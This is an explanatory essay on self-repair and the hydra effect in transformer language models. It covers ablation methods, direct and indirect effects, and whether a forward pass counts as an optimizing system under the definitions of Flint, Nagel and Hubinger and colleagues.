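# Self-repair and the hydra effect in language models, and whether they amount to optimization

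## How a forward pass works and how researchers disturb it

When a researcher disables one part of a language model during a run, the output often falls by less than that part was contributing, because later parts compute something different and make up for some of the loss. This effect is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, named one form of it after the many-headed monster, because they cut off one layer of attention heads and a later layer grew in importance. The finding has also drawn interest outside the study of network internals. Under some definitions, a system is optimizing if it tends towards a small set of states and still reaches them after a disturbance, and a network that keeps its answer after losing a working part looks at first like a candidate.

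### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. This computation is called a forward pass. Training sets the network's weights and a forward pass doesn't change them, so any response to a disturbance within a pass involves no learning.

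Most language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention layer (a set of attention heads) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Each component reads the stream, computes an output and adds it to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the residual stream as simply the sum of the original token vector and all the outputs so far. A component can remove an earlier component's output only by adding the negative of that output. The paper reports hints that some neurons and heads do this, perhaps to free up room in a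 crowded stream.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point, mixes information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a head working at the last token can bring in information about "Colosseum". Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and projects the results back into the stream. Each number that comes out of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analyzed GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

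After the last layer a normalization step divides the stream by a measure of its own size. In the variant called RMSNorm, the divisor for a vector $z$ with $d$ entries is

$$\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j^2}.$$

LayerNorm, another common variant, also subtracts the average entry first and adds a learned constant at the end. An unembedding matrix then converts the normalized vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A token with a logit one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit changes nothing. Researchers therefore either shift the logits so that they average zero or track the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens.

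Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logit of a token $t$ is a sum too. McGrath and colleagues derive it for RMSNorm. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\text{logit}(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i c_i \cdot w_t,$$

where $c_i$ is the output of component $i$ at the last position (the original token vector counts as a component) and $w_t$ is the direction in the stream that raises the score of $t$. With LayerNorm a constant joins the sum. Each term $c_i \cdot w_t / \sigma$ is the direct effect of one component. If a head's term for "Rome" comes to 0.5, the head's own output raises the logit of "Rome" by 0.5.

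One cannot simply subtract a component's term from the total in the equation to find the effect of removing that component, for two reasons. First, the divisor $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so removing one component rescales the contributions of all the others. Researchers avoid this by holding $\sigma$ at its value from the intact run when they compute direct effects. Second, and more importantly, later components read a stream that contains the outputs of earlier ones, so changing an early $c_i$ generally changes the later ones too.

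### Removing a component

To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it: they replace its output during the run and compare the result with the intact model. The replacement has to come from somewhere, and Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set out the usual choices formally. For a component whose output on input $x$ is $A(x)$:

- zero ablation replaces $A(x)$ with a vector of zeros;
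- mean ablation replaces it with the average of $A$ over some reference set of inputs;
- resample ablation replaces it with $A(x')$, the component's output on another input $x'$ drawn at random.

Zero is the simplest choice and probably the hardest to justify. Nothing in training makes zero a neutral value for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out. Suppose a head writes a large constant vector on every input, plus a small part that varies. Later components may rely on the constant, and zeroing the head removes both the constant and the information in the varying part. Wang and colleagues suspected a problem like this when zero ablation gave them noisy results.

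Mean ablation keeps the part of a component's output that is constant across the reference set and removes the part that varies, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues studied sentences in which one of two names occurs twice and the model should supply the other. They averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but preserved the grammar.

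*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues for resampling. It objects that the other two methods put the network into states it would not normally be in and remove variation that later components may depend on. An output from a real run has all the usual properties of such outputs and lacks only a connection with the present input. Researchers can also choose the other input deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with activations saved from "The Louvre is in". Both prompts are in English and concern a landmark's location, so the swap disturbs only what depends on which landmark it is.

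Resampling, though, can add a wrong signal as well as remove the right one. An output saved from the Louvre prompt, for example, may carry information that favours "Paris". Li and Janson call the removal deletion and the addition spoofing. To estimate how much of the damage comes from each, they searched for the constant replacement that hurts the model least. A constant holds no information about the input, so they reasoned that any damage beyond this minimum must be spoofing. On the repeated-name task in GPT-2 Small, the damage from the best constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. Most of the damage that the standard methods measure on this task is therefore spoofing. Resampling results also vary from one draw to the next, so McGrath and colleagues used replacements from 15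 other prompts.

The methods also differ in strength. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them on a single scale for components that respond differently to true and false statements. On this scale, +1 is the component's intact value, 0 is the midpoint at which the true/false signal is gone, and −1 is the component's value on the opposite statement. If a component has activation 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart, the midpoint is 5. Setting the activation to zero then puts the component at −5 on the scale, five times as far from the midpoint as the false statement would. Zero ablation of this component therefore does more than remove its signal, and researchers need to know the size of a disturbance to judge how well a network recovers from it.

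### Direct, indirect and total effect

The terms for comparing an ablated run with an intact one come from the statistics of cause and effect. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The total effect of the drug is the change in a patient's health when they take it and nothing else is held fixed. The direct effect is the change when they take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is the change when they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

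In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied this scheme to language models, with individual neurons and attention heads in place of the aspirin. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured how much of the resulting shift from "she" to "he" passed through each component. The method suits models better than patients because a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt under any intervention, while nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

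In ablation studies, researchers change a component of the network instead of the text. McGrath and colleagues treat the network as a causal graph whose nodes are the outputs of its components, with an arrow from one node to another if the second takes the first as input. The prompt determines every value in the graph. Let $Y$ be the logit of interest and $Z$ the component under study, with intact value $z$ and replacement $z'$. Let $M$ be everything between $Z$ and the logit, with values $m$ in the intact run and $m'$ in the ablated one. The operator $\text{do}(\cdot)$ means setting a value by hand.

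| Effect | The component itself | Everything downstream | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | replaced | free to respond | $Y(\text{do}(Z=z')) - Y$ |
| Direct | replaced | held at intact values | $Y(\text{do}(Z=z', M=m)) - Y$ |
| Indirect | intact | set to values from the ablated run | $Y(\text{do}(Z=z, M=m')) - Y$ |

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. If researchers hold $\sigma$ fixed, they can compute the direct effect without a second run, because it is the change in one term of the logit sum. (When they speak of a head's direct effect without mentioning an intervention, they mean the term itself. Ablating the head to zero directly changes the logit by minus that amount.) A head that writes only at the position of "Colosseum" has no direct effect on a prediction made at the last token, because its output never enters the stream there. It can still have a large indirect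 effect through heads that carry its output forward.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they don't have to in a transformer, which is nonlinear. Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects very nearly added up to the total when they studied gender bias.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair for a single attention head as

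$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

the change in the logit of the correct next token minus the change in the head's own direct effect. Take their example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation replaces its output with one from an unrelated text, which typically does next to nothing for the correct token, so the direct effect drops to about zero and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is about −0.5. If nothing downstream responded, the logit would drop by 0.5 as well. Suppose it drops by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

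If the logit had fallen by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda would call this downstream breakage, meaning that later components worked worse without the head. If the logit had risen, self-repair would exceed 0.5 and the model would have done better without the head. For a head that normally lowers the correct logit, however, compensation gives a negative number.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured repair after damage milder than ablation. They used deliberately crude rounding to reduce the weights of ten heads to 4-bit precision in Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and tracked the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. The heads' direct contribution to the gap fell by 1.70 logits, but the gap itself fell by only 0.54. Repair made up the other 1.16 logits, about two thirds of the direct loss.

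Self-repair defined in this way is a remainder, so it includes everything that happened between the head and the logit, whatever the cause. In the example of the 0.5 head, the same 0.3 would result if a later head wrote 0.3 more in favour of the token, or if a component that had been writing against the token wrote 0.3 less against it. Part of it could also come from a smaller divisor in the final normalization. Each component applies the same fixed function as before to a stream with different contents, and none receives a signal that something is missing.

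The result surprised McGrath and colleagues. They expected the total loss from ablating a component to at least match the direct loss, because ablation removes the component's direct contribution and may also deprive later components of input they need. In a model of 7 billion parameters, the total loss was smaller than the direct loss for most prompts and layers. Wang and colleagues had already found backup heads, which copy the right name to the output mainly when the usual heads are disabled, and called them their most surprising case of redundancy. This is a problem for researchers who use ablation to find the important parts of a network because, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, a head with a good backup looks less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues were also puzzled about why a model should have this robustness, since it protects against damage that never occurs when the model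 is in use.

When later components make up for a missing one, the forward pass could be returning to a target, as an optimizing system would after a disturbance. The output could also hold up because the network has spare circuitry, or merely because of the way its components are coupled.

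## What an optimizing system is

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimization for physical systems in general, and its definition is the one that makes self-repair look like optimization. A system is optimizing if it tends towards a small set of states (the target set) from anywhere in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and still tends towards the target set after something disturbs it on the way. The definition covers both a computer program that minimizes a function and a team of people building a house. If someone removes a wall from the half-built house at night, the builders put up another one the next day. The definition doesn't mention intentions or require a separate part of the system that does the optimizing.

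The essay gives the definition in words. In symbols, write $s_t$ for the state of the system at time $t$, $T$ for the target set and $B$ for the basin, where $T$ is a small part of $B$. Then

$$\text{if } s_0 \in B, \text{ then } s_t \to T,$$

and if a disturbance moves the state to another point $s'$ in $B$ partway through, the system goes on from $s'$ to $T$. Every basin has an edge, and a system that a disturbance pushes past the edge doesn't come back.

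### A program, a ball and a tree

Flint begins with a program that computes the square root of two. It looks for the number $x$ that minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x^2=2$. The program starts with a guess of 1, calculates the slope of the expression at that point and moves the guess a little way downhill:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \cdot 4x(x^2-2).$$

At $x=1$ the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004. The program repeats this step until the slope is almost zero.

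Suppose the guess has reached 1.3 and someone uses a debugger to overwrite it with 0.5. The slope at 0.5 is −3.5, so the next guess is 0.5035, and the guesses climb towards 1.414 again. The run takes longer but eventually ends at the same number. Few programs behave like this. If someone overwrites a variable that a program is using in the middle of a loop, the program will usually crash or return a wrong answer.

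The recovery has limits. With the step size in the essay's code, the basin is smaller than Flint's description of it as all the numbers the computer can represent. Any guess between 0 and about 15.8 leads back to the square root of two. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, which minimizes the expression equally well. At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so the program stops there with the wrong answer. Above about 22.4, each correction overshoots by more than the one before, and the guesses grow without limit. The program is also robust only to changes in the guess, and overwriting the code that calculates the slope will probably break it.

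A ball in a valley meets the definition without any computation. It can start anywhere in the valley, and it rolls to the bottom even if someone pushes it on the way. If someone turned the ball into a cube, it would stop where it was. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would otherwise stop it, so this system recovers from more kinds of disturbance. Flint concludes that optimization comes in degrees, with the ball alone near the weak end.

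The tree is the most useful example for thinking about damage. Its target set contains every arrangement of matter in which the tree is fully grown, and its basin contains every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. If someone cuts off a branch, the tree keeps growing, and it can even sprout a new trunk after being cut down at the base. It ends up with different branches than before, so it reaches a different member of the same target set, which the definition allows. A language model that gives the same answer by a different internal route after losing an attention head would be a similar case.

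### Cases the definition excludes

Most physical systems don't recover in this way. If someone moves a billiard ball while the balls are still bouncing around the table, they come to rest in a different arrangement. A small push changes a satellite's orbit only a little, but the satellite stays in the new orbit. Flint excludes both because an optimizing system has to undo the disturbance, and it isn't enough for the effects to be small.

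Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier defined optimization by its results: part of the world ends up in a state that some agent ranks highly and that was unlikely to come about on its own. Daniel Filan objected that under such definitions a bottle cap can be an optimizer, because it keeps water molecules in a small region when they could be almost anywhere. Flint replies that the capped bottle has no basin larger than its target. The water starts and stays inside, and a molecule placed outside would not tend to go back in.

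This reply partly depends on how one draws the basin. If the basin includes all the arrangements in which some of the water is outside the bottle, it is larger than the target. An ordinary cap would still fail, because it doesn't bring any water back. A cap that let molecules in but not out would pass, since in a sealed room the stray molecules would eventually hit the cap and get trapped. An optimizing system must therefore move towards the target from outside it, not just stay there once it has arrived.

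### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Optimization comes in degrees, so Flint proposes three measures for comparing systems. One is robustness, which covers how many dimensions a system can be disturbed along without changing where it ends up, and how large a disturbance it can absorb along each. A self-driving car in a city can recover if someone moves it to another place on the road, but perhaps not if someone changes a few critical bits in its computer's memory.

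Duality is the extent to which a system can be divided into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it acts on. A system in which a robot moves a vase divides easily into the robot and the vase. Such a system often copes well with changes to the vase and badly with changes to the robot. A tree has no such division. Even its DNA is not a separate optimizing part, because DNA does nothing without the cells around it, and damage to the DNA of a few cells hardly affects the tree's growth.

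Flint uses the same idea to answer another of Filan's puzzles, which is whether the liver is an optimizer of income, since a person can't earn money without one. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the question about the liver needn't have an answer, just as it makes no sense to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. On this view, it would also be a mistake to ask whether a backup head is an optimizer, because the definition applies to a whole system, which here would be the forward pass.

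Retargetability is the extent to which a tiny change can give a system a new target while leaving it just as robust. Altering a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place in the valley. The tree is less retargetable than the robot and more so than the ball, because growing leaves of another shape would take the same genetic change in all its cells.

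Flint classifies a robot with the goal of moving a ball to some destination as a goal-directed agent, and a tree as an optimizing system but not an agent. A feed-forward neural network that identifies faces is classified as an AI system but not an optimizing system. The essay gives no argument for this last classification. The reason is presumably that a feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, with no loop like the one in the square-root program to bring a disturbed value back. Self-repair puts this classification in question, because a forward pass of a language model has no loop either, yet McGrath and colleagues found that its later layers can make up for much of what an earlier layer would have contributed.

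Even if a forward pass did qualify as an optimizing system, the model wouldn't necessarily be an agent. In a review that appears with the essay, the reviewer objects that Flint never explains what separates agents from other optimizing systems. The reviewer proposes that agents learn, meaning they can steer many different environments towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one they are in. A ball in a valley can't do this, and a network's recovery from losing an attention head isn't evidence that the network can.

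### Purpose as feedback

The idea that a system's response to disturbance reveals its goal is much older than language models. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow looked for a notion of purpose that would apply to both machines and animals. They called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, such as contact with another object. A torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful in this sense, but a clock isn't, because it doesn't run towards any final condition.

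"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" argues that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next. A target-seeking torpedo turns left because the ship is to its left, and it stops turning when it points at the ship. The paper also describes acts that receive no new signal from the goal once they begin. A snake striking at a frog gets its information before it starts to move and can't correct the strike if the frog jumps. For a network, the corresponding question is whether a later component responds to an error left by an earlier one or would have produced the same output anyway.

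The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a more detailed account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). Nagel considers a system in some state G, such as a human body at its normal temperature. One variable changes in a way that would take the system out of G if nothing else changed, as when the air gets colder. Other variables then change to keep the system in G, as when blood vessels near the skin narrow and the muscles begin to shiver. Self-repair has the same outline. The ablation corresponds to the colder air, and the changed outputs of later components correspond to the shivering.

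This outline also fits a ball at the bottom of a bowl. When someone pushes the ball up the side, gravity pulls it back, but few people would say that the ball has a goal. Nagel therefore requires the variables involved to be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment doesn't already fix the value of another. For the ball, the distance from the bottom and the shape of the bowl completely fix the restoring force. Shivering meets the requirement because cold air and still muscles can occur together, as they do when the mechanism that links them fails. The requirement is meant to exclude passive equilibria, in which a single physical relation ties the correction to the disturbance.

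Nagel and Flint thus disagree about the ball. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, sides with Flint. It says that optimizing systems have no accepted formal definition, and that most attempted definitions include any system with an attractor, the term for a target set in dynamical systems theory. The page accepts this result, although very simple attractors seem poor examples of optimization, and suggests that the more interesting optimizers are agents. The disagreement matters here because some self-repair may be passive. Any self-repair that comes from a smaller divisor in the final normalization follows from arithmetic, and in this respect it is more like the ball than like shivering.

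### Optimization as search

A competing definition concerns only how a system works internally, not whether it recovers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A planning program searches through plans in this way, and the algorithm that trains a neural network searches through possible weights.

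The paper distinguishes what a system optimizes from what it has been optimized to do. The designer of the bottle cap searched through possible tools for keeping water in a bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer, however well it holds the water. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of image-classifying networks, which training has optimized to make few errors but which generally don't optimize anything themselves. They think plants mostly follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, so they would presumably not count the tree as an optimizer.

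They also explain why behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether a system is optimizing. One can describe any system, even a brick, as maximizing the objective of doing exactly what it does. That objective doesn't help predict what the system would do in a new situation.

Hubinger defended defining an optimizer by its internal mechanism in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021). Filan pointed out that training mostly selects networks for their behaviour, so a behavioural definition might seem more natural. Hubinger agreed about training but replied that a network that searches and a network that has only a collection of heuristics can give identical outputs in training and then behave differently elsewhere. He also wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, which depends partly on how simple the optimizer's mechanism is. Judging that simplicity requires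 a description of the mechanism.

The two definitions classify several of these cases differently. Some entries below apply a definition to a case that its source doesn't cover.

| Case | Flint: returns to a target | Hubinger and colleagues: searches by an objective |
|---|---|---|
| Square-root program | yes | yes |
| Ball in a valley | yes | no |
| Tree | yes | no |
| Bottle cap | no | no |
| Network that classifies images | no | not in general |
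| Program that scores every option once and picks the best | doubtful | yes |

Self-repair alone is weak evidence of optimization in the search-based sense. An ablation experiment can show that a later attention head wrote more after an earlier one was removed. To show search, researchers would have to find the options the network compares and the objective it uses to score them. A backup head that copies a name to the output may not compare any options.

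The search-based definition has problems of its own. Hubinger and colleagues say that their real concern is systems that push consistently towards some unsafe objective, and they admit in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for that. It can also be hard to decide whether a system represents an objective explicitly. Consider a line of code that replaces $y$ with

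$$y\left(1.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}xy^2\right).$$

With $x=2$ and a starting value of 0.5, repeating the line gives 0.625, then 0.693, then 0.707, which is $1/\sqrt{2}$ to three places. The line is one step of Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by successive corrections, with the algebra already worked out. If someone overwrites $y$ with another value in the basin, further repetitions bring it back toward $1/\sqrt{2}$, but the code contains no objective and compares no options. Training could in principle give a network fixed steps of this kind, which would count as optimization under Flint's definition but not under a literal reading of the search-based one.

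### Optimizers that take one step

Under Flint's definition, optimization has to happen over time, because a system must be away from a target before it can return to it. Some programs solve optimization problems without gradually approaching the answer. To minimize $x^2-6x+10$, a program can work out the slope, $2x-6$, set it to zero and solve for $x=3$. It never improves a rough answer. If someone changes the 6 to an 8 partway through, the program returns 4 and nothing corrects the mistake. Critics object that a definition of optimization should include programs that find the exact minimum, as well as programs that test many options side by side and keep the best.

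It is better to accept that Flint's definition leaves these programs out. Flint treats a program as part of a physical machine, so even these programs follow a path through the states of a computer as they run. But following such a path doesn't mean that a program can get back on course after a disturbance. We can use "maximizing" for finding the best option and "optimizing" for improving step by step. "Optimizing" then covers less than it does in computer science, but the definition still picks out a real ability, which is to correct errors along the way.

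A forward pass runs its layers one after another and ends after a fixed number of them. Flint considered a version of the definition that fits this, under which a system need only tend towards its target up to some chosen time. Flint's reason was different, though. Trees die and power supplies run out, so no physical system keeps its target over a long enough period.

### The choice of states and targets

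The definition compares the size of the target set with the size of the basin, and both depend on how one describes the system. Suppose we add ten on/off switches to any system that has a target. The rules turn the switches off at every step, and the switches affect nothing else. They can start in any of 1,024 settings but always end in the same one, so the basin becomes 1,024 times as large while the target set stays the same size. Adding enough idle switches can therefore make any weak optimizer look as strong as one likes. Requiring the simplest adequate description of a system may not solve this problem, because people may disagree about which description is simplest.

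Comparing sizes is difficult even without the switches. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* points out that "smaller" has no obvious meaning when the number of states is infinite. A square-root program may end up anywhere in a narrow interval around the right answer, but that interval contains as many numbers as the whole positive number line, where the program could have started. The interval is smaller if we compare lengths instead, but lengths depend on the scale of measurement, so the result again depends on the choice of description.

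How strongly a system seems to optimize can depend heavily on how one describes its states. For example, a metal bar that is hot at one end will even out in temperature if left alone. If one describes the bar by its temperature at each point, it goes from any of a huge range of patterns to a single uniform one, and does so again if someone reheats one end, so it looks like a strong optimizer. If one describes it by the motions of its atoms, states with nearly uniform temperature are by far the most common, so the target set takes up almost the whole basin and the bar looks like a weak optimizer. Flint uses the second kind of description to argue that the universe, which tends towards disorder, is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

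The choice of target raises a similar problem. The billiard table fails the definition if its target is one particular arrangement of the balls. It passes if the target is any arrangement in which they have all stopped, because they still come to rest after one is moved. A satellite in a low orbit doesn't tend to return to that orbit, but drag from the thin air will eventually bring it down, so it does tend towards being wreckage on the ground. *Defining optimization* describes the extreme case, in which one declares that whatever happened was what the system was optimizing for. It doesn't regard this as a serious threat, but says that a good definition has to deal with it. A simple precaution in experiments is to name the target before disturbing the system.

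### The program that sets a variable to zero

Suppose a program does nothing but repeatedly set $x$ to zero. Whatever value $x$ starts with, or is later changed to, it is zero one step later. The program has a single target state and a basin that includes every value of $x$, and it recovers from disturbances of any size. Flint's other measures don't exclude it either, since the code and the variable are easy to tell apart and changing one character of the code can give it a new target. Apart from being so simple, it looks like an excellent optimizing system.

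One possible reply is to accept the result, as *Defining optimization* does for simple attractors generally. The 1943 account by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow offers a more informative reply. The square-root program uses the current value of $x$ to calculate how far and in which direction to move it, so different errors lead to different corrections. The zeroing program never reads $x$, so it has no feedback and, by the 1943 standard, no purpose. The same distinction applies to a network. If a late component wrote a large constant vector on every input, it would swamp the effect of any disturbance to the earlier layers and keep the output steady without correcting anything.

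### Whether "despite perturbations" adds anything

The reviewer of Flint's essay argues that the part of the definition about disturbances is redundant, because a system that reaches the target from every state in the basin will still reach it after a disturbance moves the system to another state in the basin. The reviewer concludes that Flint has restated the standard notion of an attractor, a connection Flint acknowledges.

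The argument is sound as long as a disturbance changes the system's state but not its rules. Overwriting the guess in the square-root program meets this condition. If the state is taken to be just the guess, rewriting the line that calculates the slope changes the rules, so the program's behaviour under the old rules doesn't determine where it will end up. Flint avoids the distinction by counting the whole computer, including its code, as part of the state. A narrower description requires deciding whether each disturbance changes the state or the rules, and for ablation the answer isn't obvious. Replacing an attention head's output overwrites a value that later layers read, but it also disables part of the machinery that would have computed the answer.

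## Testing a single forward pass against the definition

A forward pass fits Flint's definition if depth plays the part of time and the residual stream is the state. Each layer then takes the state one step further:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream before layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes from it. The state has to include the stream at every token position, because attention heads read from earlier positions. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 32 layers, has 4,096 numbers in the stream at each position, so its state for a 100-token prompt consists of 409,600 numbers. Together with the weights, these numbers determine everything that happens in the remaining layers.

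Under this mapping, ablating a head disturbs the state but leaves the rules for the rest of the pass unchanged. A forward pass uses each head only once, so the ablation affects later layers only by changing the numbers in the stream. In the square-root program, by contrast, every step uses the slope calculation, so disabling it would ruin all the later steps.

### Where the mapping fits badly

The square-root program repeats one rule, but every layer of a transformer has its own weights. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) calculated how each layer of Llama 3.1 8B passes on a very small disturbance. Early layers mostly rotate it, while late layers rotate it much less. On a scale where 1 means that a layer's strongest directions keep their orientation, the score rises from about 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, largely because late layers add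 less to the stream relative to what they carry unchanged. The match between the directions in which one layer writes most strongly and those to which the next layer is most sensitive is little better than chance. If one layer corrects an error, there may therefore be no later layer that does the same, and a disturbance could be inside the basin of attraction at layer 10 but outside it at layer 20.

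A forward pass also has few steps. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and if the square-root program started at 1 and stopped after 32 steps, it would only have reached about 1.12. So we can ask whether the state gets closer to a target during a forward pass, but we can't require it to get there.

Researchers can add steps by running some layers more than once. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) does this with ordinary language models and no retraining, but it has to blend the states from successive rounds to keep the process stable. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem in image classifiers whose blocks add their outputs to a running state, much as transformer layers do. When they trained networks that simply reused the same block at many depths, the numbers in the state grew uncontrollably.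 Repeating a step that brings the state closer to a fixed target would be safe, so these results suggest that layers are not generally such steps.

The last difficulty is the choice of state space. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the stream's statistics drift with depth, so the same information may take a different form at layer 5 and layer 25. A fixed region of the stream is therefore a poor target, because the state could get closer to the right answer while moving away from the region. Belrose and colleagues trained a separate translation for each layer, called a tuned lens, which turns the stream at that depth into next-token probabilities. These predictions tend to converge smoothly on the final output. A target is easier to state for them than for the raw stream, although two streams that give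 the same prediction halfway through can still lead to different answers.

### Three candidate targets

The simplest candidate is the output of the intact run. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) used the intact run as their standard. They moved the stream of Llama 3.1 8B to various points on a two-dimensional grid and followed it through the later layers. After a move at layer 7, 15 or 23, the stream returned fairly close to its path in the intact run, but after a move at layer 0 or 31, it often ended up far away.

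Using the undisturbed run's own endpoint as the target is nearly circular, because every undisturbed run reaches it. The test can still fail, since a disturbed run may not return to that endpoint. But a network passes whenever it holds its output steady, even if that output is a mistake. McGrath and colleagues use a target of this kind, the token that the intact model ranks highest. They limit the problem by using factual prompts that their model can complete correctly.

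Rushing and Nanda instead track the correct next token. The text fixes this target before anyone disturbs the model, but its weakness is that the model has no access to it. After "She put the keys on the", both "table" and "counter" are reasonable, and which one the text contains may be a matter of chance. A forward pass can at best move toward what the context supports.

Low prediction error avoids this problem. The usual measure of error, called the loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Averaged over many texts, it is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so a good prediction can divide its probability between "table" and "counter". Jastrzębski and colleagues show why layers that add to a running state should lower it step by step. If every layer's output is small, the final loss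 is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_\ell) + \sum_{j=\ell}^{L-1} F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j},$$

where $h_L$ is the state after the last layer and $\mathcal{L}(h_j)$ is the loss if the model made its prediction directly from $h_j$. The last factor is the gradient, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the final loss, and it can do so by making each layer's output point against the gradient.

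Belrose and colleagues checked this in Pythia 6.9B, an open language model. At every layer, the output pointed at least slightly against the gradient in 95% or more of cases. The alignment never exceeded a cosine of 0.05, so at most 0.25% of the output's squared length lay along the gradient. This is still much stronger alignment than chance would produce, since random directions in a space with over eight million dimensions seldom reach a cosine of 0.0006.

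In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) fitted a linear formula at each layer of many models to predict the next token from the residual stream. The error fell by roughly the same factor from each layer to the next. In GPT-1 the factor is about 0.993, so the error falls by only about 7% between the first of its 12 layers and the last. The measure is crude because the formula predicts the token's number in the vocabulary, and these numbers are largely arbitrary.

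All these measurements come from undisturbed runs, and a steady fall in error doesn't imply that the network can correct errors. On an assembly line, a car gets closer to completion at every station. But if someone removes a door after the station that fits doors, the car leaves the factory without it.

Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis suggests how later layers could replace what is missing. Under this hypothesis, each layer's input is a rough guess at the final output, and the layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose an early component writes a signal that some task needs doing, such as copying a name. The first head that can do the task does it and writes a signal that it is done. If researchers ablate this head, the "done" signal is missing, so a later head responds to the first signal and does the task instead. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), which studies models that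 make predictions from tables of data, cites self-repair as evidence for iterative inference. Using iterative inference as evidence that self-repair is a return to a target would then be circular.

### Erasure and repair in a toy model

McGrath and colleagues give a toy model that reduces the question to two lines of arithmetic. A context $u$ sets the value of a component, $x=u$, and a later component adds a response $f$:

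$$y = x + f(x,u).$$

They ask which responses would leave the output $y$ unchanged when someone sets $x$ to zero, and give two:

$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)},$$

$$f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x=u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

Suppose $u=3$. With erasure, the output is $3-3=0$ before the ablation and $0-0=0$ after it. With self-repair, it is $3+0=3$ before and $0+3=3$ after. The total effect of the ablation is zero in both cases, but only self-repair preserves an answer that depends on the context.

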